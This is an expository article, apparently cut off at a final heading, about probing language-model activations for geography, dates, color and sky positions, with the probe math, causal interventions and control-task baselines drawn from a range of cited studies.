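# Scoring language-model representations of geography, time, color and space against external facts

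## What counts as ground truth for a language model's representation?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The network turns every word into a long list of numbers, and researchers have spent years working out what information those numbers contain, such as whether the list for "Lisbon" includes anything about where Lisbon is. To check, they need a correct answer from outside the model. Most of what people write about has no such answer, or none precise enough to score the numbers against. A few subjects do: places have coordinates, events have dates, colors have measured similarities, and in a story about objects in boxes, each box has definite contents after every sentence. Researchers use these answers to test what language models represent.

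### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Names usually take several tokens. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that 97% of a large set of names of places and historical figures took more than one token in Pythia, a family of open research models. The median was three tokens.

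The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

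$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step. The vector $h_\ell$ at one token position is an activation. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023 on which much of this research relies, it has 4,096 entries. For a name of several tokens, researchers usually take the activation at the last one. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole name.

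### Fitting and scoring a probe

None of the 4,096 entries comes with a label such as "latitude". A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict an outside quantity from activations, and it is usually linear, meaning that the prediction is a weighted sum of the entries. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, the study behind much of the current argument, ran tens of thousands of names through Llama-2. They stacked the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row per name, put the true coordinates or dates in $Y$, and found the weights $W$ by ridge regression:

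$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\lambda = 0$, the method is ordinary least squares.

The penalty matters more than it may seem to. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out its effect one direction at a time. Center the data on zero and choose axes along which the activations are uncorrelated. The weight on any one axis is then

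$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $c$ is the covariance between that coordinate and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along the axis, and $n$ is the number of examples. Along an axis where activations hardly vary, $\sigma^2$ is close to zero. Without a penalty, a tiny covariance that arose by chance gets divided by almost nothing and turns into a huge weight. With a penalty, the divisor cannot fall below $\lambda/n$, and the quiet axis stays quiet.

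The standard score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and a probe that always guesses the mean has an $R^2$ of 0. On new data, $R^2$ can be negative because a probe can do worse than guessing the mean. A probe with a high $R^2$ can still make large errors. If the years of death in a test set have a standard deviation of 400 years, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.75 has a typical error of 200 years, which is accurate enough to tell Romans from Victorians but not to make much finer distinctions.

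A probe must be scored on names left out of its training, because ordinary least squares with 4,096 weights and fewer than 4,096 training names can reproduce almost any list of labels exactly, including random ones. Stricter tests leave out a whole country or century (a held-out group), which prevents the probe from relying on a place's neighbors. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which researchers fit the same kind of probe to the same items with random labels and compare the two scores.

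### Reading information out is not the same as using it

A good score on new names shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it, as Gurnee and Tegmark said of their own probes. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a hypothetical network whose activation has two parts. One part contains a model of the world, but the rest of the network reads only the other part. A probe would find the world model even though the world model has no effect on the network's output.

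The remedy is a causal intervention: change the activation, and observe whether the output changes as predicted. Emneby and colleagues did this with birth years in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" and read off which digit it expected next, a number that stands for the decade. Then they took a base person, perhaps born in the 1920s, and a source person, perhaps born in the 1980s, and replaced one component of the base person's activation with the source's:

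$$\Delta a = (v^\top a_{\text{source}} - v^\top a_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the direction the probe found. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its predicted decade should move from the 1920s toward the 1980s.

The probe without a penalty read birth years best, explaining about 93% of their variance, though some of that is overfitting because the researchers fitted and scored it on the same 8,000 names. Swapping along its direction left the average squared distance between the predicted decade and the source's decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe explained only about 75% of the variance, but swapping along its direction cut the average to 7.1. The comparison favors ridge somewhat, because the researchers chose the penalty that made the intervention work best. Even so, a direction they trained on the outcomes of interventions, without regard to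 how well it read birth years, did only a little better, at 6.4.

Part of a model can also influence its answer even when probes can barely read the relevant information there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 paper on vision models that count objects, reports this for tokens in the middle layers. In the final layers, probes read the count well, but changing those tokens had little effect. Barez and colleagues note that a model may hold the same information in a second place, so a failed intervention does not prove that the model doesn't use that information.

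### What an orbit has and a friendship lacks

Probes and interventions both need a right answer to compare with, and physics has unusually good ones. The simplest example is one planet going around a fixed sun. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, generate such orbits from the equation

$$\frac{d^2\vec r}{dt^2} = -GM\,\frac{\vec r}{\|\vec r\|^3},$$

where $\vec r$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and they set $GM$ to 1.

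The planet's complete state consists of two numbers for position and two for velocity, which together determine all of its future motion. When masses differ from case to case, as in the simulated solar systems of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the state must include them too. It still determines the next position, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

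The law is also separate from the training data, which contains only a sequence of positions and never the inverse-square force. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well without any notion of force. Isaac Newton's law explains the ellipses and applies to other problems too. Researchers can therefore test which of the two a network has learned, as both Vafa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did. Anyone can compute the force vector at each point in exact units, so a probe's error is an error in force rather than a difference of interpretation.

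New cases are also very easy to generate. Liu and colleagues draw the shape, size and orientation of each orbit at random and integrate the equation numerically, with error tolerances of $10^{-8}$. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million training sequences. Researchers who suspect that a network has memorized its orbits can test it on a million new ones.

Some sentences describe things that are harder to measure, such as "Their friendship survived the lawsuit, though neither of them thought the verdict was just." No list of numbers fully describes a friendship, justice has no unit, and no equation predicts next year's friendship from this year's. Researchers do ask people to rate such sentences. Li and colleagues observe that many terms people understand well, such as "is socially toxic", are hard to formalize, and that human labelers are often the practical substitute. But a probe trained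 on those ratings measures agreement with the raters, and when two raters disagree about whether a verdict was just, there is no external record that can settle the question.

### Partial ground truth

Some domains fall between the orbit and the friendship because only some of their answers are fixed. Li and colleagues similarly note that nobody can write down a mathematical model of the people, pens and paper behind images of handwritten digits, but that each person was certainly trying to draw one of ten figures. A partial ground truth is an external reference of this sort, which fixes the right answer for some properties of a domain without giving a complete law for it.

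Geography was an early choice because it has ground truths "beyond local relations", as Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) point out in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* Earlier probes mostly tested single attributes or local relations, such as whether a given person is a writer. The paper's dataset of 3,527 cities has about 6.2 million pairwise distances, all determined by 7,054 coordinates. A model could get many individual facts right and still have no arrangement of the cities that fits all the distances. In the paper's experiments, probes could tell whether two countries share a border more than 80% of the time for every model tested, but their predictions of coordinates missed by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometers on average.

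Coordinates and dates are values that people measured or recorded in fixed units, for purposes unrelated to language models. This makes them hard to dispute, but the supply is finite. Liétard and colleagues had 249 countries and territories, and no one can generate a thousand more for a fresh test. The values also don't follow from a general law, so Lisbon's latitude can't be derived from Madrid's.

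For color, the reference is a set of measurements of how different colors look to people. CIELAB, a color space built on such judgments, has one axis for lightness, one from red to green, and one from blue to yellow, and distance in it approximates perceived difference. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) places English color words in this space using 330 standard color samples from the Munsell chart, each with 51 naming judgments. A word's position is the average of the samples that people gave that name. Unlike a place's latitude and longitude, this reference depends on how people see colors and how English speakers name them.

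In other tests, the answer follows from the text and a few rules. If a passage puts the lamp to the left of the sofa and the sofa to the left of the door, then the lamp is to the left of the door, whether or not the room exists. Stories in which things change work the same way. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses passages about seven boxes. In one, the apple starts in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Someone puts the watch into Box 1, removes a jar from Box 2, and moves the apple to Box 1. Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple. These boxes are more like the orbit than a map is, because they have a complete state and a transition rule that gives the next state from the current one, and a program can generate as many new cases as needed. But the researchers chose the rules, so following them doesn't show that a model represents the world outside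 the passage.

### Surface statistics or a model of the world

These tests were meant to settle an older argument about whether language models can learn meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Patel and Pavlick, in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, describe the usual complaint as a lack of grounding, the ability to tie a word to its actual use in the world. A probe score cannot refute an a priori argument about meaning. Gurnee and Tegmark asked a narrower question that experiments can address, which is whether a language model learns "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations that reflect the real world. They took the second possibility literally and tried to extract a map. They concluded that models do learn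 such representations, but claimed to have found only basic ingredients of a world model, since a map does not predict what happens next.

Superficial statistics can predict external facts very well. The standard way to measure them is with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, regardless of context, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz gives the example of "sharp", whose vector is the same whether the word describes a pain or a suit. The vector for a longer name is the average of its words' vectors. These vectors are a clear case of surface statistics, but there are good reasons to expect them to contain geographic information. Texts about neighboring places share words for language, culture and weather, and texts about people of the same era share its vocabulary. A probe could exploit these shared words even if the model had not built a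 map of anything.

A score needs a baseline for comparison. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each score with a floor, the score that simple inputs already reach. Li and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of a world model, which counts as learned only if no equally simple function could have read it directly from the input data. They note that word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of many aspects of the world, including geography. In their view, Gurnee and Tegmark had shown that the map was present, but showing that the model had learned it would take more work.

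## How accurately can places and dates be read from a model's activations?

### An early test with small models

Liétard and colleagues thought language models might learn geography from text that mentions nearby places together. For example, people often write about the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö, and thousands of such mentions might show which cities are near each other, even across a border. The researchers put the name of each city with at least 100,000 inhabitants into three short sentences, such as "She moved to X", and ran the sentences through five models. Four were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words. The fifth was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts the next word. For comparison, they added Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings learned from news articles.

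They wanted to know whether the models' representations of the cities were isomorphic to the real map, meaning that the two have the same arrangement. A linear probe tests this because it can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points but cannot bend it. They trained the probe on 80% of the cities and measured how many kilometers it missed the others by. Then, as a control task, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities and trained the probe again, ten times over. Their score is the share of the control error that the real probe removes:

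$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with true coordinates}}{\text{error with shuffled coordinates}}.$$

With the larger BERT, the linear probe missed by 3,077 kilometers on average, roughly the distance from Paris to Cairo. With shuffled coordinates it missed by 6,911, so the error reduction was about 0.55. GPT-2 did worst, at 4,498 kilometers. Word2Vec's error was 3,447 kilometers, lower than that of every model except the larger BERT. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec had the lowest error, at 2,612 kilometers.

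Liétard and colleagues also compared the cities' vectors directly, without a probe. In Word2Vec, the average cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way) was 0.51 for two cities in the same country and 0.24 for two cities in different countries. In GPT-2, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. This difference of 0.01 is not evidence that GPT-2 represents geography, but it doesn't prove that geography is missing, because vectors in models like GPT-2 tend to be similar whatever the words. The researchers concluded that the models had learned only limited geographic information. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did have smaller errors than the smaller versions.

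### Six datasets and a linear probe

Gurnee and Tegmark thought the earlier models were probably too small. The largest of those models had 345 million parameters, while the largest Llama-2 has 70 billion, about 200 times as many. They tested three sizes of Llama-2 and six of Pythia (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters) on three datasets of places and three of dates.

The world dataset contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years. The New York City names come from the city government's list of schools, churches, bridges and similar sites. The probe predicts the year of death for historical figures, which ranges from 1000 BC to AD 2000, the release date for songs, films and books, and the publication date for *New York Times* headlines. The researchers put all works by the same creator in either the training data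 or the test data, because otherwise a probe could date a Stephen King novel from his other novels.

They trained a separate probe for every layer. In all six datasets the scores rose through the first half of the network and then leveled off. These are the $R^2$ scores of the linear probes on test names, 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model:

| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
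| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Garg, who later reanalyzed these datasets, reproduced the New York City result on the smallest model, with a score of 0.218. If the songs, films and books were spread evenly over the 70 years from 1950 to 2020, their dates would have a standard deviation of about 20 years, and an $R^2$ of 0.885 would leave a typical error of about 7 years. A probe that accurate could tell a Beatles song from a Madonna song but could not reliably put the Beatles' albums in order.

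Larger models did better on every dataset. The Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2, even at similar sizes. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also tested a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. Its $R^2$ was never more than 0.02 above the linear probe's and was often lower. On headlines in the smallest model, it scored 0.467, compared with 0.564 for the linear probe. The paper presents this as strong evidence that models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can read them out. But both probes had to predict latitude and longitude, so the comparison does not test whether some other way of describing a location would fit the activations better.

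Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place name barely changed the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name or writing names in capitals lowered them noticeably. For headlines, reading the activation at a period added at the end instead of at the last word improved the score, perhaps because the model summarizes the sentence there.

A linear probe on Llama-2 has between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each coordinate, which leaves plenty of room for memorizing. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained much smaller probes on only the largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most from name to name. As they added components, the rank correlation, which measures only whether names are in the right order, rose much faster than $R^2$. They concluded that space and time account for enough of the variation to appear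 among the top dozen or so components, and that a probe needs its other weights mainly to convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years. The very largest components separated types of names, so a probe limited to two or three of them predicted locations poorly.

### Does the probe supply the map?

An error in kilometers means different things in different places. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a 500-kilometer error, which is serious for a city on the US East Coast but much less so in Siberia. For their stricter tests they used proximity error, which compares each prediction with the predictions for all the other names. If $y_i$ is the true location of place $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted one, the proximity error is

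$$\mathrm{PE}_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,j : \|\hat y_j - y_i\| < \|\hat y_i - y_i\|\,\}.$$

The error for Boston is the share of names whose predictions landed closer to the real Boston than the prediction for Boston did. A perfect probe scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. The largest Llama-2 scored 0.071 on average on the world dataset, so about 7% of the predictions landed closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place did.

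They then raised an objection to their own result. Suppose that a model contains no map, only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country: one direction $u_c$ for "is in France", another for "is in Japan", all at right angles to each other and of length 1. Training a probe on latitudes could then produce the weights

$$w = \sum_c \phi_c\, u_c,$$

where $\phi_c$ is the average latitude of country $c$. For any place in France, only the France feature is active, so the probe's prediction $w^\top a$ is the average latitude of France. It would put Lille and Marseille in the same spot, but since most countries are small compared with the distances between them, its $R^2$ on a world map could still be high. The model would have learned which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned from its labels where the countries are.

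If this were the whole story, a probe that had never seen a French place would have no idea where to put one. The researchers therefore trained a series of probes, each with one country left out entirely, and did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years. These are the average proximity errors for the largest Llama-2:

| Dataset | Group left out | Error with group in training | Error with group left out |
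|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the error there more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. Maps of the predictions show that the probe tended to put the unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has its own spatial features and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees.

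The result rules out a model that has only unrelated country features. As the researchers acknowledge, the model could still have a larger set of yes-or-no features that cross borders, such as "in Europe", "on the Atlantic coast" and "speaks a Romance language". A probe could learn from Spain and France where places with these features tend to be, then put Portugal in roughly the right region without having been trained on it, even if the model didn't represent coordinates.

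Leaving out a century or a decade hardly affected the probe's accuracy, but that test is easier than leaving out a country. When the 1970s are missing, the probe only has to place those works between the 1960s and the 1980s, while a country at the edge of a continent has neighbors on only one side.

The probe might also be adding together unrelated directions in the model, such as one for the latitude of a city and another for the latitude of a lake. To test this, the researchers left whole types of names out of the probe's training data. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and stayed at 0.149 for historical figures. It rose much more for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation for these works stayed high, so the probe still put them in roughly the right order, but it shifted their dates because the types are not equally common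 in every period. The directions for different types therefore largely coincide. This test doesn't address the country objection, however, because lakes are in countries just as cities are.

The data comes from English Wikipedia, so it leans toward English-speaking countries and includes far more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The researchers rewrote these in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that they would not be reading the activation at the word "Iowa", but the word is still in the model's input.

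### Inside a single city

New York City was the clear failure: when a borough was left out, even the largest model's error was 0.433, only a little better than chance, and the smallest model's was 0.473. But the largest model had improved most on this dataset, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that sufficiently large models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

Results from more recent models of moderate size don't yet support this. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 9 to 20 billion parameters on Los Angeles and London. The researchers gave the models coordinates instead of place names, asked them to describe the surroundings, and checked details such as "a five-minute walk from the beach" against Airbnb listings. Without further training, two of the three models gave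 descriptions that were less accurate than ones drawn at random from the same city. When the researchers grouped the models' activations into clusters and plotted them on a map of Los Angeles, the clusters were scattered almost at random. After the models were trained on the listings, probes located places more accurately in all three. The clusters formed connected regions when a trained model was also given each location as a continuous vector instead of digits. The suggestion about very large models remains open, because these models are smaller than the largest Llama-2 and reading coordinates is a different task from recognizing the name of a bridge.

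Models' answers show a similar drop in accuracy from countries to cities. In *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle GPS coordinates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the country correctly 96.5% of the time but the city only 23.0% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 81.1% and 12.9%. These scores are for answers, and a model may fail to express something that a probe could find in its activations.

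### An axis drawn from a few examples

One way to stop a probe from supplying the map is to give it almost no labels. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, did this with commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for use in search. Companies sell access to these vectors while keeping the activations of their models private. The researchers pick a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, such as a very northern and a very southern place, and add up the differences between their vectors:

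$$d = \sum_{(p,\,q)} (p - q).$$

Every other place then gets a score for how closely its vector aligns with $d$. The method fits no parameters, and with two pairs it uses only four places, far too few to learn the latitude of every country.

With two pairs and a Google model, the scores had a correlation of 0.796 with true latitude and 0.941 with true longitude. A straight line fitted to the scores would therefore explain 0.63 of the variance in latitude and 0.89 in longitude, the squares of those correlations. The test set was a small selection of famous places, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for Llama-2, but they make it hard to argue that the geography comes only from the labels. Some errors were large. For example, the method put the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

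For time, Feuerstein and colleagues used State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. With three pairs of speeches as examples, one model put about 90% of all pairs in the right order and the other about 80%. They also used daily news from 2020 to 2025 to test dates outside the period covered by the examples. The method ordered days between the early and late examples well, but the axis did not extend to earlier or later days. They conclude that it reflects how news topics drifted in that period and is not a general scale of time. Llama-2 probes lost little accuracy when a decade was left out of their training data, but that result should be read with caution because most of those tests also used dates between known ones.

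The models in this study are no longer new (OpenAI's ada-002, one of the main ones, dates from 2022), and embedding models serve a different purpose from chat models. The study therefore does more to extend the earlier findings to other kinds of models than to update those findings.

### A flat map or a globe

Longitude, unlike latitude, jumps from 180 to −180 in the Pacific, so places near each other can have very different values. Fiji, at about 178° east, and Samoa, at about 172° west, are 10 degrees apart on the globe but 350 degrees apart as numbers. Feuerstein and colleagues noticed that cities between Tokyo and Manhattan, going across the Pacific, lined up in the right order despite this jump, which would make sense if the vectors were arranged in a loop.

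On a globe, a place with latitude $\phi$ and longitude $\lambda$ has three coordinates:

$$x = \cos\phi\cos\lambda, \qquad y = \cos\phi\sin\lambda, \qquad z = \sin\phi.$$

A model could represent places as points on a globe, with coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$. A linear probe for those coordinates would then work very well, but a linear probe for longitude would do worse because longitude is not a weighted sum of the three. The choice of coordinates is therefore part of the hypothesis, and a mediocre score can mean either that the model lacks the information or that the researcher chose the wrong coordinates.

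Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare how well different shapes describe a model's activations. For each shape, they calculate how far apart any two items should be, look for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces these distances, and score it on held-out items. For cities around the world, a sphere fitted best in all three small models they tested. The margins were modest. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the sphere scored 2.29 on their logarithmic scale of fit, and the next-best shape scored 2.12. They warn that scores for different shapes are often close and that a model may hold several arrangements at once.

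*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) tests seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, against the positions of 188 objects in the night sky: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulas and clusters. The researchers put each object's name into 25 phrases about its neighbors, such as "on star maps X lies beside", and ran the phrases through the models. They kept only the eight largest principal components of the activation at the end of the phrase and fitted a linear map from these to the object's three coordinates on the sphere. They predicted each object's position using a map fitted without that object.

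In six of the seven models, the predictions were clearly better than chance. At the best layers, $R^2$ peaked at 0.65 to 0.85 and the median error fell to 12° to 21°. Two random points on the sky are typically 90° apart, and a constellation usually has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the probe was often off by about one constellation.

Leaving out one object is an easy test, because the Orion Nebula is easy to place when the constellation Orion stays in the training data. But unlike the imagined country probe, a probe with eight inputs has too few weights to assign a separate position to each of 88 constellations, so most of the arrangement must already be present in those eight directions. In this respect, the result is stronger than a score from a probe with thousands of weights.

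Berdnikov and Liokumovich used the distances between objects in the activations to test whether the model arranges them on a sphere or on a flat star chart. Astronomers give positions in declination, the sky's version of latitude, and right ascension, its version of longitude. On a flat chart, two objects that are neighbors in the sky would be far apart if they were on opposite sides of the line where right ascension starts again at zero. The researchers fitted the squared distances with a weighted sum of contributions from the sphere's coordinates and from the chart's. Declination is almost the same in both, so only right ascension could distinguish them. The chart's right ascension had a weight of zero or below, while the matching coordinates of the sphere had clearly positive weights. The researchers therefore found no flat chart, at least in the eight largest components. Distance from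 the center of the sphere also didn't consistently follow a star's real distance from Earth, so the arrangement isn't a three-dimensional map of space.

This arrangement depended heavily on the wording. With phrases about other subjects, such as "the temperature of X is", the signal in the top eight components fell almost to zero, and in the top 32 it was weak and faded in later layers. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for a place's location hardly changed the scores, but they read the activation at the name itself and used all of its dimensions. They argue that at that point it is useful for a model to prepare for any question that might come next. The sky study uses only the strongest directions and reads them at the end of the phrase, where the model is about to name a neighbor. The sky study also began with more varied phrases and kept the kind that worked best, so its published scores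 are somewhat favorable.

The one exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose activations gave a much poorer map. Yet when the researchers asked it for coordinates and let it reason first, it placed more than 70% of the objects within 1°, and the other models with a reasoning mode were similarly accurate. These models can therefore place objects more accurately than the probes, whose error was 12° or more, and it is unclear what the models use the sphere for, if anything. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a study of arithmetic, separates four claims that a probe score can conflate: that the information is readable, that the activations form a certain shape, that the shape belongs to the concept in question rather than a related one, and that the model's output depends on it. The sky study has good evidence for the first two and some for the third,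 but it doesn't test the fourth. It also leaves open whether the sphere comes from the statistics of words, which is how *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains similar shapes.

### Letting the probe choose what to predict

A model can represent even a simple quantity like the year in more than one dimension. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) looked at the years 1900 to 1999 in a small version of GPT-2, after another technique had separated out the parts of the activations related to years. The years formed a curve and appeared along it in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. A linear probe reads positions along a straight line, so it misses any information encoded in the curve's bends.

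The obvious response would be to guess the right shape in advance, as with the sphere. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids the guess. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the release year $z$, and looks for the weights that predict it. The Manifold Probe looks for a function of the year, $f(z)$, at the same time as it looks for the weights:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda_w \|w\|^2 + \lambda_f J(f).$$

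Here $x_i$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, and $J(f)$ is a penalty that grows as $f$ becomes more wiggly. The function must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because otherwise the best solution would be to predict zero for everything. The method first finds the function that the activations predict best, then the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Together, the functions describe the curve or surface on which the model's representations of years or locations lie.

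Modell applied this method to the smallest Llama-2, using the songs, films, books and US places from the earlier study. For time, the best function was almost exactly the year itself, so the straight-line probe had already found the most readable feature, although there were others. For space, the activations predicted the best function better than they predicted latitude or longitude, and three functions stood out clearly from the rest. The method also gives a path along which to move the activations. When Modell moved them toward a chosen year in the early and middle layers, the model became more likely to complete a sentence about a work's release date with a year close to the chosen one.

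He then recombined the functions so that each would be near zero for as many inputs as possible. Each of the new functions for time picked out roughly one decade between the 1950s and the 2010s, with $R^2$ scores between 0.34 and 0.44. Many of those for space picked out a single US state. These functions look very much like the yes-or-no features of the country objection, but they don't prove the objection right, since a linear probe could also single out one state if the model stored places on a smooth surface that bends through enough dimensions. Gurnee and Tegmark had conjectured something in between, with the model storing a mesh of reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighborhoods, and representing each place as a mixture of the nearest points.

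## How much of the probe score is already in the words?

A linear probe on Llama-2-7B explains 78.5% of the variance in historical figures' years of death and 78.8% of the variance in the release dates of songs, films and books. Garg also predicted the same dates from the spelling of the names, without any language model. This explained 60% of the variance for the historical figures but only 16% for the songs, films and books, so most of the first score was available from spelling alone, but little of the second. How much a probe score shows about a model therefore depends on how well a much simpler method can predict the same thing.

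### Control tasks

Checks of this kind go back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They worried that a probe with enough training data might learn the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the model.

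To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. Nothing about the language predicts these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real part-of-speech task and 71.2% on the random one. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the random one. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. This is a good reason to distrust small gains from more flexible probes.

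*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random label is the same in every sentence. The best solution to the random task is therefore a lookup table that repeats each word's label from the training data and guesses the most common label for new words.

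Place names raise a different problem, because a probe can use words in the names as clues to location. If the training data includes some names that begin with "Iowa's", the probe can use that word to place the others. A control probe trained on shuffled coordinates doesn't detect this. Each name normally appears only once in the data, so memorizing the training names doesn't help with the test names, and the control should score about zero. That score rules out pure memorization, but shuffling also destroys the clues in the names, so the real score looks more impressive than it is.

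### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg's solution is to compare each score with two reference points. Let $T$ be the quantity to predict, such as latitude, let $I$ be the full input to the model, and let $O$ be a simple description of that input, which the researcher has to declare in advance. The floor and the ceiling are

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

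The numerator in each fraction is the average uncertainty about $T$ that remains for someone who knows $O$ or $I$. The floor is therefore the best $R^2$ that any method could get from the simple description, and the ceiling is the best it could get from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers the share

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

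A probe can score below the floor because a model does not have to keep every letter of a name in a form that a probe can read. $U$ is then negative. A score at or below the floor doesn't prove that the model lacks a map, but it provides no evidence of anything beyond the simple description.

The ceiling matters because a score can fall when the data get worse, even if the model doesn't. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, a model must infer how much their true effects differ, which the input doesn't state. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the $R^2$ of a probe for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because less can be inferred from noisier results. The share of the headroom that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so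 the lower $R^2$ isn't evidence that the model had stopped tracking the precision.

A high floor can also leave a probe almost no room to score higher. Other researchers had reported that probes on a chat version of Llama-2 could predict a user's age group with 98% accuracy. Garg trained a classifier on just the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, and it was also 98% accurate, unsurprisingly, since language models had written the conversations while playing users of a given age. The probe's near-perfect accuracy is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model represents its users.

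### What spelling reveals

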